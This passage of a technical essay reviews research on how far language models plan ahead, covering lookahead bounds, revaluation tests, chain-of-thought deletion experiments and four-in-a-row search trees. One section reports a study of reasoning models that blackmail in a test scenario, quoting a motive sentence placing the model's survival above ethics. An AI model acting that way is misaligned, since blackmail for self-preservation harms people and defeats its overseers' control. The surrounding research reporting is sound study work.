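where r₁ is the reward for taking a, the other terms are the rewards that follow, and the maximum is over the later actions. The policy takes the action with the highest value and counts every reward after the k-th as zero. The greedy planner at the doors has k = 1 and the two-step planner has k = 2. When two actions tie, the policy falls back on a score for how promising each action looks by itself.

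Let H be the number of steps in an episode and R_max the largest possible reward for one step. Wang and colleagues prove that in some environments the policy falls short of the best possible total by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The worst-case loss therefore grows with H/(k + 1).

The proof constructs such an environment from a chain of segments, each k + 1 steps long. At the start of a segment, the policy chooses between a good action and a decoy. Neither yields any reward for k steps. At step k + 1, the good action yields R_max and the decoy yields nothing. The next segment then begins either way. The policy computes zero for both actions and the fallback score ranks the decoy higher, so the policy misses the reward in every segment.

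In a 13-step episode, the policy with k = 2 misses four rewards. Looking three steps ahead reduces the loss to three rewards, and looking five steps ahead reduces it to two. The policy has to look twelve steps ahead to reduce the bound to zero. In a 25-step episode, the policy with k = 2 misses eight rewards.

This is a worst case because every reward is just out of range and the fallback score is always wrong. If the score favoured the good action, the same policy would collect every reward. A poor total is therefore an unreliable measure of k. An experimenter learns more by moving one reward farther away and finding the distance at which it stops affecting the first choice.

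Wang and colleagues also prove that a policy using only the step-by-step score can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward, and that one step of lookahead prevents this in some environments. This lookahead adds the next reward to the present one, which is k = 2 in the formula above. The proof takes the score as given and then constructs an environment where following that score leads to large losses. But a score that already reflected long-run value would guide even a greedy policy along the best path. How far the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends on how much information about the future the model's scores contain, which cannot be determined from the proof.

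### Traps for language-model agents

The same paper tests agents on questions whose answers lie in a knowledge graph, a store of facts in which labelled links connect people, places and things. The agent starts at an item named in the question and follows links to the answer. Every graph contained at least one valid route. Wang and colleagues changed only the rule for selecting links, keeping the language model and the rest of the agent fixed.

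The single-step rule took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the best accumulated scores. The lookahead rule simulated two steps, choosing greedily after the first. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulated routes of up to three steps and used a language model to compare whole routes. It then made one move and planned again.

A first move counted as a trap if it had one of the best immediate scores but led somewhere much worse than another available move did, such as a region with no route to the answer. At least one other first move had to leave the question solvable. These labels come from the graph and don't depend on what any agent did. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

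| Selection rule | Average step of first error | Took a trap first | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Accuracy rose in the same order. On ComplexWebQuestions, the dataset with the lowest scores, the four rules averaged 59.8%, 63.3%, 66.5% and 71.8% across four language models and two agent frameworks. FLARE with the small Llama-3.1-8B beat single-step selection with the much stronger GPT-4o in five of six comparisons and trailed by 0.1 points in the sixth.

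Beam search took traps more often than the single-step rule but answered more questions correctly on all three sets, probably because it kept other routes open. The first-move trap rate therefore measures the first decision and is a poor substitute for the final score.

The rules performed equally well when the agent's first move was forced to be correct, and all failed when it was forced into a trap. This is good evidence that the difference between the rules arises mostly at the first decision.

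Even if the lookahead rule were extended to three steps, a system following it would still turn left behind door C, because 3 is more than 1, and would never find the 10. It would value C at 4 and choose B. A system's measured horizon can therefore be short because it examines too few continuations, as well as because it stops looking ahead too early.

The larger problem is that the main experiments made the single-step agent greedy by design. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy rule, but these experiments do not test whether models follow it. They show how much worse an agent does when it ignores later steps. To find out how far ahead a model plans when it reasons freely, experimenters have to change the reasoning it writes, as they have done with four-in-a-row.

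A second set of tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household in which a wrong action can make the goal unreachable. An agent that alternated reasoning with action completed 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, reached 77.4% by thinking before it acted, without FLARE's search. The difference between the two higher scores is less than one task in 200. The paper describes the trained agent as having partial lookahead, so training may supply much of what the added search provides.

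### Swapping the rewards or the links

A trap test shows whether a distant reward affects a choice, but reveals little about what the system has stored. The system may have traced the route to the reward, or it may have learned earlier that one door is good. Revaluation tests distinguish these possibilities by changing part of the task after learning, without giving the system new practice at the starting point.

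The idea comes from animal experiments. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the psychologist Edward Tolman. His rodents explored a maze without any reward, and when a reward was later placed in it, they quickly found the shortest route there. Tolman took this as evidence for a cognitive map, an internal representation of how places connect.

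In the simplest version, a system learns two separate paths. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $1. After some practice, any competent learner given a choice between starting in room 1 and room 2 will choose room 1.

The experimenter now makes one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the money moves, so that room 5 holds $1 and room 6 holds $10. In transition revaluation, the money stays where it was but the last links swap, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. In both cases the experimenter places the system in rooms 3 and 4 and lets it walk on from there. The system sees everything that has changed but never revisits rooms 1 and 2. It then chooses a starting room again, and after either change the right choice is room 2.

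The prediction depends on what the system stored. It may have stored a cached value for each room, a single number for how much reward that room has led to in the past. Walking on from rooms 3 and 4 updates the numbers for those rooms and the ones after them, but the numbers for rooms 1 and 2 remain at $10 and $1, so the system still chooses room 1.

A successor representation stores, for each room, the rooms that the system expects to visit afterwards, and keeps the rewards in a separate list. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of later visits to room s′ from room s, and R(s′) is the reward there, the value of a starting room is

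V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

For room 1, M contains one visit to room 3 and one to room 5. After the rewards swap, the system looks up the new amount in room 5 and gets V(1) = $1 and V(2) = $10, so it correctly switches to room 2. After the links swap, the system has not walked from room 1 since the change, so its entry for room 1 still lists room 5. It computes V(1) = $10 and wrongly stays with room 1.

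An agent with a full model of the task stores each link separately and traces the route when it has to choose. After the links swap, it traces the route from room 1 to room 3 to room 6 and predicts a reward of $1.

| What the system stores | Entry for room 1 | After the rewards swap | After the links swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Worth $10 | Chooses room 1 (wrong) | Chooses room 1 (wrong) |
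| Successor representation | Leads to rooms 3 and 5 | Chooses room 2 (right) | Chooses room 1 (wrong) |
| Full model of the task | Leads to room 3 | Chooses room 2 (right) | Chooses room 2 (right) |

Passing reward revaluation alone does not show that a system plans, because a successor representation can pass by multiplying its stored expectations of future state visits by the new rewards, without tracing any route. Transition revaluation, which changes where actions lead instead of the rewards, is the harder test.

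Even that test needs controls. In the example, the right answer always changes, so a system that switches rooms whenever anything happens will pass. Such a system will fail a control in which room 5 falls from $10 to $9 and the right answer stays the same. A system with cached values could also pass without tracing a route at the moment of choice, if it replays old experiences between the change and the test and so updates the values of rooms 1 and 2 to reflect the new amounts.

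Language models complicate the comparison further because, if a prompt describes every room, all the links stay in the context window and the model can go back to them when the question arrives. A correct answer after the links swap then suggests that the model combined the links at some point, but we can't tell from it whether the model worked out the routes as it read or only when asked.

### A habit that looks like planning

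Psychologists often use a related design, the two-step task, in which some changes happen by chance instead of being made by the experimenter. As *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes it, a participant first chooses between two options. Each option leads to its usual second stage 70% of the time and to the other stage 30% of the time. The participant then makes a second choice, which may pay money, and the odds of payment drift slowly.

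Suppose the left option usually leads to stage X and the right option to stage Y. A participant chooses left, lands in Y by a rare chance, and wins. If they act from simple habit, they will choose left again because that choice was just rewarded. If they plan, they will see that Y is now worth reaching and choose right, which leads there more often. Researchers therefore usually treat switching after a rare win as a sign of planning.

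*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) used simulations to show that, under certain conditions, strategies without any model of the task can produce this signature. A rule such as "after a win in Y, choose right; after a win in X, choose left" would be enough. Because the odds of reward drift slowly, the place of the last win predicts which first choice is likely to be rewarded next, and a learner can pick up this rule through practice alone. After a win that followed a rare transition, the rule gives the same choice as planning would, without predicting where the options lead.

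Swapping the transitions distinguishes a planner from a participant who follows the rule. If the experimenter tells the participant that left now usually leads to Y, a planner that has just won in Y chooses left at once. A participant following the rule keeps choosing right until new practice corrects it.

A participant who shows only habit on the standard version of the task may be able to plan but have no reason to. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which planning did not improve accuracy on that version. Akam and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the task has to be random enough to distinguish planning from habit but predictable enough to make planning worth the effort.

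### CogEval and the models of 2023

Momennejad and colleagues gave written versions of revaluation tests to eight language models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. Their protocol, CogEval, repeats each test across different maps, subject matter and conditions, so that success on one version isn't mistaken for a general ability. They used six maps and presented the same kinds of structure as rooms, social ties or relations between objects. They collected 30 responses per prompt at each of three temperatures for three OpenAI models, and one response per prompt at each temperature for the other models.

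In one prompt, room 1 leads through room 3 to $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to $50 in room 6. The reward version then raises the amount in room 5 to $100, while the transition version reconnects room 3 to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the better start instead of room 2.

This example contains a shortcut. One path has only odd-numbered rooms and the other only even-numbered rooms, so a model could find the room with the largest reward and pick the starting room with the same parity. This shortcut gives the right answer after the reward change but the wrong one after the link change. Some of the other CogEval prompts remove the shortcut by numbering the rooms out of order or replacing them with people.

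The models did well on a few of the simpler structures, where remembering a route was enough. In harder ones they invented connections or went round in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that their evidence did not support the idea that planning emerges without special prompting or training. They also cited earlier work in which systems built around an explicit model of their environment, including DeepMind's MuZero, failed at reward revaluation, so having a model of a task does not guarantee that a system will use it flexibly.

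A follow-up, *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023), suggests that part of the problem was GPT-4's difficulty combining abilities it already had. It notes that language models often proposed moves between unconnected rooms but recognised the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately. The researchers built a planner from several calls to GPT-4, in which one call proposed a move, another checked it, and others predicted and evaluated the result. On the CogEval map they selected as the hardest, this planner made no invalid moves and found the best route to the larger reward every time.

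On reward revaluation, however, the planner only matched the other assisted methods, which included giving GPT-4 two worked examples. All of these did better than GPT-4 with a plain request, so GPT-4's failure without help was partly due to its default behaviour. Mondal and colleagues' four tasks did not include the link swap, but they did include a detour test that removes a link after describing the map. The planner beat the other methods on that test. The models tested are now several generations old, and the results are useful mainly for the design of the tests.

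### Links stored in pairs

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested 11 open models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, for example that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The model then answered a question about an unstated relationship, such as how Carol is related to Alice. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, without examples or extra training, and performed equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

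A model could achieve this success by working out Carol's place in the whole family as it reads and storing the result, or by storing the two links separately and combining them when a question requires it. Both methods would give the same answers to ordinary questions.

Qin and colleagues separated them by combining the internal records of two prompts. In the second prompt, Alice has a mother, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They kept the first prompt's record of the link between Alice and Beth, but replaced everything from the second relationship onwards with the record from the second prompt. If the model had already stored Carol's place in the family, the replacement should make her Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link from Beth to Carol, she should remain Alice's granddaughter.

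The answers generally matched the second prediction across models and settings. The models stored the links mostly in pairs and combined them when needed, much like the full model in the revaluation table. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where some answers shifted towards the transplanted family and a few matched it closely. So for some questions, the models also seem to use information worked out in advance. The authors do not know why this happens only for some questions.

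The models also represented names separately from positions in the family tree. When Qin and colleagues replaced the internal record of "Beth" with that of "Eve", who held the same position in another family, the models treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. With a more selective edit, they made the models give contradictory answers, that Beth was Alice's daughter but that Beth's mother was Daisy. Experimenters who change a link should therefore test it in both directions, because a model can use the new link in one direction and the old one in the other.

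These experiments give better evidence about stored structure than CogEval could, because they change the records directly instead of inferring them from mistakes. But they cover only two links at a time and involve neither rewards nor a choice of action. They show how a model can combine relationships when a question requires it, which is necessary for tracing a route, but they do not show that an agent traces long routes unprompted. Qin and colleagues add that written reasoning may change the map while the model is using it.

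### Paying now for the next step's reward

In the tests described so far, a system's choice determines which reward it reaches. The unit test in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* instead checks whether a system will accept a loss now to improve its own situation one step later. The table gives the reward at the current step.

| Choice at the previous step | Defect now | Cooperate now |
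|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

In either row, cooperating earns half a point less than defecting on the current step. But it also moves the system to the lower row for the next step, where every reward is one point higher. If the system weights the next step's reward by γ, cooperating gives the higher total reward when γ is greater than ½. A system that always defects averages −½ per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

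The 2020 experiments used simple learning algorithms that were meant to be short-sighted. With ordinary training, the learners defected, as expected. Many began to cooperate when an outer process repeatedly replaced the worst performers in a group with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only its present reward, but the outer process favoured those with a history of cooperation.

A second route to cooperation involved neither selection nor foresight. Q-learning is an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the reward from each action. With γ = 0, it still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The study's explanation is that a learner tends to repeat itself, so most of its cooperative steps follow other cooperative steps. Suppose each choice follows the same choice with probability q. The average rewards that the learner records are then

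defecting: q × (−½) + (1 − q) × ½ = ½ − q

cooperating: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

Once q exceeds ¾, cooperating has the higher average. The learner credits its present action with a benefit that came from the previous one. As in the two-step task, a system makes the far-sighted choice without looking ahead.

Nobody appears to have published results from this test on a language model, and the test is not easy to adapt to one. A learning algorithm receives the rewards directly, whereas a language model has to read about them in a prompt or be trained further on the task. If a model cooperates after reading the table, it may be imitating a far-sighted character. Its training text describes many people who save, invest and keep promises, and a sensible player in a story about this game would cooperate.

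The result is still informative despite this objection. If the model defects when the experimenter removes the next-step benefit from the prompt, a later consequence has affected its present choice, which is what the definition of the planning horizon requires. But the horizon may belong to the character and change with the prompt. An experimenter can check by describing the player as an impatient gambler in one version and a patient investor in another, or by giving no description. Cooperation that persisted across many such prompts, and in unfamiliar tasks written in an invented language, would be harder to attribute to imitation.

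Training the model only on its present reward would be a more direct test, because each cooperative step would then lower the reward it is trained on. Continued cooperation would still be ambiguous, since the Q-learning runs show that a learner can learn to cooperate by crediting the wrong action. To resolve this, the experimenter would have to break the link between consecutive steps during training, for instance by setting the previous choice at random, and then check whether the model still cooperated.

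## Cutting passages from a model's written reasoning

The courier dispatcher may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it chooses a vehicle, and in one of them it may predict that a van will get stuck at the sixth address. An experimenter can delete that paragraph while keeping the brief the same, give the shortened text back to the model as if the model had written it, and check whether the model still chooses the bicycle. If the choice changes more often than it does between unedited runs, the choice depended on the deleted paragraph.

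The result also depends on whether the model can keep reasoning after the cut. If it can, it may write the missing prediction again; otherwise it must answer using only the remaining text.

### Early tests on exam questions

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most chains were three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the assistant to answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

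In one question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Asked what share of all Huhulians have at least four, the assistant multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. In the edited chain, the 24% became 20%. The assistant then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered reasoning even though the question still gave 24%.

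On algebra problems, the assistant's answers with the full chain and with no chain differed more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, they differed less than 10% of the time, probably because the assistant could answer most of these questions without the chain. Reasoning can change many answers without making them much more accurate. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, truncating the chain changed more answers than on any other set except algebra, but reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

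Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole chains of thought with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, so longer text alone did not explain the benefit of written reasoning. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, which suggests that the benefit came from their content and not from a code hidden in the wording. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning.

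Counting changed answers misses any shift too small to change the answer. *LIFT* (2025) instead measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls when the chain stops before step i:

s = ln p(answer | question, full chain) − ln p(answer | question, steps before i)

If the cut lowers the probability of an answer from 90% to 60%, s is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, although the model would still give that answer more often than any other. Neither measure shows how the model arrived at the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than how it works internally.

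### Deleted ideas that come back

Forcing an answer right after the cut can hide the importance of a plan. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. If the model's next sentence is a decision to check the result another way, but it has to answer immediately afterward, it will probably still answer 20, and the decision will seem to have had no effect.

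Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's effect by resampling. They go back to the point just before the sentence, let the model write the rest of its reasoning 100 times, and keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare the final answers with those from 100 runs that keep the original sentence. They did this for 20 chains of thought on hard mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step had the largest effects under resampling, whereas calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer early.

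The deleted idea can still return later in the same run. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample again each time it does, and call the number of attempts needed to get rid of it the sentence's resilience. They then measure importance only in runs where the idea never returns:

importance = Σₐ p₋(a) × ln [p₋(a) / p₊(a)]

Here p₊(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence in place, and p₋(a) is its probability when the idea is absent throughout. The sum is zero if the idea makes no difference.

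They applied this method to four reasoning models in a test scenario where blackmail is possible. Some of the chains contained sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences had the lowest resilience in every model, disappearing after about one to four attempts to remove them. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would shift the probabilities of two equally likely outcomes by roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects. When the removed idea was allowed to return later in the chain, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

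Macar and colleagues also found that unnatural edits understate the effect of reasoning. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and other reasons to hold back. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other chains, mostly had effects close to zero. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A model whose behavior barely changes after a clumsy insertion may still depend heavily on its own reasoning.

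### Written lookahead in four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used deletion to test lookahead specifically. They used the game four-in-a-row, played on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, pieces don't drop to the bottom of a column. The researchers chose the game partly because models' training data probably contains much less about it than about chess.

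They held a tournament among 27 models, counting some twice because they ran with different reasoning settings. Every pair played four games, 1,404 in total. They had access to the full reasoning of only 14 models, which left 9,696 reasoning traces from 1,092 games. For the others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the developers release only summaries.

GPT-5 converted each trace into a search tree. A candidate move is at depth 1, the opponent's reply at depth 2, the model's next move at depth 3, and so on. Each move by one player is a ply. GPT-5 could include only moves explicitly considered in the trace. On 140 traces that a person had also converted by hand, the two versions agreed on the maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on the entire tree in 75%. GPT-5 found 97% of the human annotator's moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4, but it also added some incorrect moves at each depth, so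 the total move counts were nearly the same.

The models' average maximum depth was 1.78 plies, and individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. People playing the same game appear to look 4 to 6 plies ahead, according to *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023).

The two figures aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted what the models wrote, while van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search program to people's moves and measured how far ahead the program searched. The latter group acknowledge in their 2023 study that their estimate contradicts what players reported, and that the later moves in a plan are looser than the first few. The fitted program also often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and the estimated depth fell when the researchers added a rule to stop it earlier. The people in the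 study had practised for hours, whereas Collins and colleagues found in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) that people rely on fast, shallow simulation when they first encounter a game. A language model may also look further ahead in its activations than it writes down. The comparison therefore shows that the models wrote short lines of play, but it doesn't show that people look about three times as far ahead.

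Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this breadth, depth did not help predict the win rate. There were only 14 models, and breadth and depth were correlated, so the regression could easily have missed a modest benefit from depth.

### The weight on later positions

To find out which parts of a written tree went with the chosen move, Chen and colleagues scored each position s with a function h(s). It adds points for pieces near the centre and for unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts points for the opponent's. They then computed a value V(s) for each position by working back from the end of the tree:

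- V(s) = h(s), if the trace goes no further than s
- V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max V(s′), if the model moves next
- V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min V(s′), if the opponent moves next

The positions s′ are those considered after s in the trace. The formula takes the maximum on the model's turn, because higher values are better for the model, and the minimum on the opponent's turn. According to the formula, the model is more likely to choose a candidate with a higher value.

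The weight γ ranges from 0, where nothing after the candidate move counts, to 1, where only the positions at the ends of the written lines count. Suppose a move in the centre leads to a position worth 6, but the opponent's best reply reduces this to −8. A move at the edge leads to a position worth 4, and the best reply reduces it to 3. The centre move then has a value of 6 − 14γ and the edge move 4 − γ. A player prefers the centre if γ is below about 0.15 and the edge if it is higher.

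The fitted γ was close to zero for all 13 models with enough usable trees. The version with γ = 0 predicted moves better than the version with γ = 1 for every model. On turns where only one version predicted the move correctly, the γ = 0 version was right 1,236 times and the γ = 1 version 512 times. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a search-based program predicted people's moves better.

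A model with a γ of zero can still respond to threats. The function h counts the opponent's unblocked lines, so a player who relies on it alone will tend to block a line of three before the opponent can complete it. An immediate score can thus already contain information about the future, which is also a difficulty for Wang and colleagues' lookahead theorem. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

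The estimate also depends on the features in h. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set, γ was zero for 10 models but 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. They describe these values as small, but each is large enough to switch the player in the example from the centre to the edge. The γ = 0 version still predicted moves better than the γ = 1 version for every model.

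Uneven trees may have made lookahead seem less useful than it was. If a trace includes the opponent's reply to one candidate move but not to another, the γ = 1 version scores the first move after the opponent has improved their position and the second before the opponent has replied. A model that mostly wrote out replies to its favourite move would then seem to choose against its own lookahead. Chen and colleagues checked whether their method could distinguish the two versions by generating artificial choices from each and fitting both. The method identified the right version for 12 of the 13 models. But this check is informative only if one of the two formulas describes how the model chooses, and a model could use its written replies in some other way.

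### Deleting a branch and restoring it

For the deletion experiment, Chen and colleagues used traces from three of the models, here labelled A, B and C. Claude Opus 4.7 marked which candidate move each paragraph belonged to and how many plies ahead it looked for each move it mentioned. The researchers then edited the trace, marked the reasoning as finished, and gave the model at most 64 tokens at temperature zero to state its move, so that it could not write a new analysis.

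Every edit removed the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise copy it. Removing only these paragraphs changed 0.0% to 2.1% of moves, which serves as a rough noise floor. The experimenters then also removed every paragraph about the chosen move and any comparison that mentioned it. In further runs, they restored some of these paragraphs. As a control, they did the same with the largest branch the model had considered but not chosen. The table gives the percentage of moves that changed.

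| Edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen branch removed | 32.0% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Paragraphs naming only first moves restored | 4.1% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Paragraphs naming only opponent's replies also restored | 3.7% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Control: unchosen branch removed | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Control: first-move paragraphs restored | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Control: reply paragraphs also restored | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

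Cutting the first-move paragraphs lowered the rate by 27.9 points in A, 36.3 in B and 55.7 in C, or 87%, 94% and 93% of the effect of removing the branch. Cutting the reply paragraphs as well lowered it by another 0.4, 0.4 and 2.1 points, or about 1%, 1% and 3% of that effect. In two of the models, restoring first-move paragraphs in the control raised the rate by about a point, so a difference of 0.4 points means little.

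Removing the chosen branch had a far larger effect than removing the largest other branch, so the gap left in the text can't be the whole explanation. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affects the choice. Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

### Whether deep lookahead goes unused

The labels record only which moves a paragraph names, not how the model formed its opinion of them. Suppose a model follows a candidate move through three replies in its trace, then concludes in a new paragraph that the candidate is strong. If that paragraph names no other move, it counts as a first-move paragraph. Restoring it gives the model the result of the deeper analysis without the analysis.

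Another experiment by Macar and colleagues shows that reasoning can carry the influence of something it never mentions. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected chains of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. When they moved sentences from these chains to a prompt without the hint, the model gave the wrong answer more often, and the effect grew with the number of sentences moved. Similarly, a verdict in four-in-a-row could still reflect a line of play that has been deleted.

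The fitted γ is evidence against this explanation. If deeper analysis had determined the verdicts, the values of the later positions should have helped predict the moves, whichever paragraph the verdict was in, but they mostly didn't. This argument assumes that the formula roughly describes how the models evaluate positions, which is uncertain for the reasons above.

The order in which the experimenters restore the paragraphs matters too. If the first-move and reply paragraphs both support the same move, whichever kind they restore first will account for most of the effect. The courier's customer had the same problem when her remark about signatures appeared in both the transcript and the notes. Restoring only the reply paragraphs would show how much they can contribute by themselves. If this also brought the rate down from 60% to 5%, the two kinds of paragraph would be interchangeable, and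 the experimenters would have no reason to call either kind unused.

The experiment also never restored paragraphs about the model's own later moves or paragraphs that mixed moves from different depths, such as "if I play here, they play there, and then I win". Its last step is therefore a narrow test of deep lookahead. However, only 2.1% to 3.7% of moves still changed with these paragraphs missing, so they had little effect on the final decision.

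Even the first-move paragraphs may have had their effect by naming the chosen square rather than by evaluating the move. Removing the whole branch also removes most mentions of that square, and restoring these paragraphs puts its name back. A control could restore a sentence that names the square without judging it.

When the experimenters deleted the whole chosen branch, Model A kept its original move in 68.0% of turns, Model B in 61.2% and Model C in 39.8%. The board was still in the prompt, and most traces probably still contained an opening survey of threats. The models could have recomputed the move from the board and survey without writing anything, or they could have settled on it before they began to compare candidates. Probes of hidden states during reasoning can help distinguish these two explanations. Some positions also leave only one sensible move, such as blocking a line of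 three, which any competent player would find again.

The models ran at temperature zero, so the count of changed moves also misses any deletion that lowered a move's probability but left it the most likely move. Measuring the probabilities directly, as *LIFT* does, would show the drop.

A more direct test would change a deep consequence instead of deleting it. The experimenter could take a trace that has just considered the opponent's reply to a candidate move, replace the continuation with one in which the model loses, and let the model write its own verdict and choose a move. If the verdict changes, the deeper position has affected the choice through the verdict. The replacement would have to be something the model could plausibly have written at that point, because unnatural insertions had little effect on the blackmail decisions.

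The evidence so far supports the conclusion that once these three models have written a short assessment of their candidate moves, the longer lines of play add little to the final choice. This is narrower than the conclusion Chen and colleagues draw, and it leaves open whether those lines shaped the assessment. The result also comes from one game, and the analysis of reasoning did not cover the leading closed models of the time or any model released since.

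### Why a model might ignore its own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the models cannot carry out the required calculation. *LinTree* (Kang, Teh and Lee, 2026) describes written reasoning as a search tree flattened into a single sequence, in which a model extends a partial solution, gives up on it and goes back to try another. To use a distant position, the model has to identify which branch it belongs to and carry its value back through each earlier choice. Transformers may do this poorly when the relevant passages are far apart.

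The models may also have learned to look for obvious threats and respond to the most urgent, rather than compare the best outcome for each side. This would fit the higher win rates of models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats.

Ignoring distant positions, and so having a low γ, may be a reasonable response to unreliable forecasts. If a model predicts each of the next three plies correctly 70% of the time, it gets all three right only about 34% of the time (0.7³). Evaluating a position that will probably never occur can make the model's choice of move worse, so it may do better by relying on the position right after its own move.

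None of this explains why the models write the longer lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that models face little pressure to save effort. Thinking ahead takes effort for people, so they have reason to stop when it doesn't help them decide.

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tested two search methods in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. In one, a model writes out a flattened tree of possible futures, and in the other, it guides a separate search program. They report that search can significantly improve play in chess, Connect Four and other games. But better play doesn't show which part of the tree was responsible, because a search can also help by getting the model to consider more first moves.

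A model may ignore its lookahead because its forecasts are often wrong or because it cannot use them. To tell which, an experimenter could have a game program insert the correct position and the opponent's actual best reply at each step. If wrong forecasts were the reason, the model should begin to give its lookahead more weight, at least after some practice. A model that cannot carry values back through the tree would continue to choose as before.

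## Comparing behaviour with measurements inside the model

When Chen and colleagues deleted the reasoning about a chosen move in four-in-a-row, the models often made that move anyway, either because they worked it out again or because they had already settled on it. Both explanations predict the same moves, so more games would not help us choose between them.

Couplets raise the same difficulty. If an experimenter changes the last word of the first line from "fright" to "rain", several words of the second line may change even if the model is improvising, because it may also start writing about the weather. To distinguish planning from improvising, the experimenter has to find out whether the model's activations contain the rhyme word before the second line begins, and then change that word in the activations without changing anything else.

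### Reading activations and changing them

A transformer passes its text through a stack of layers, and at every token each layer produces a list of numbers. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each list. To find out whether one of these lists contains information about a later word, an experimenter can train a probe. The simplest kind computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

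where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers fitted to examples, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The experimenter fits the probe on texts where the later word is known and tests it on new ones.

A good score means that the activations predict the word, but the model may never use this information. To test whether it does, the experimenter changes the activations and lets the model continue writing. Ablation sets part of the activations to zero, patching replaces them with activations from a different prompt, and steering adds a vector that points from one option towards another. The logic is the same as closing a street in the dispatcher's brief, except that the change is inside the model.

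### A predictable animal

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) used probes to predict features of a model's answer from its activations before the answer began. In each of four model families, the predictions were better for larger models. The study treated this as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of its tests and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. They used a probe to predict, from the activations at the last token of the prompt, which of the four most common animals would appear. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B. It was near 0.6 for two of the Qwen-3 models and lower for the others.

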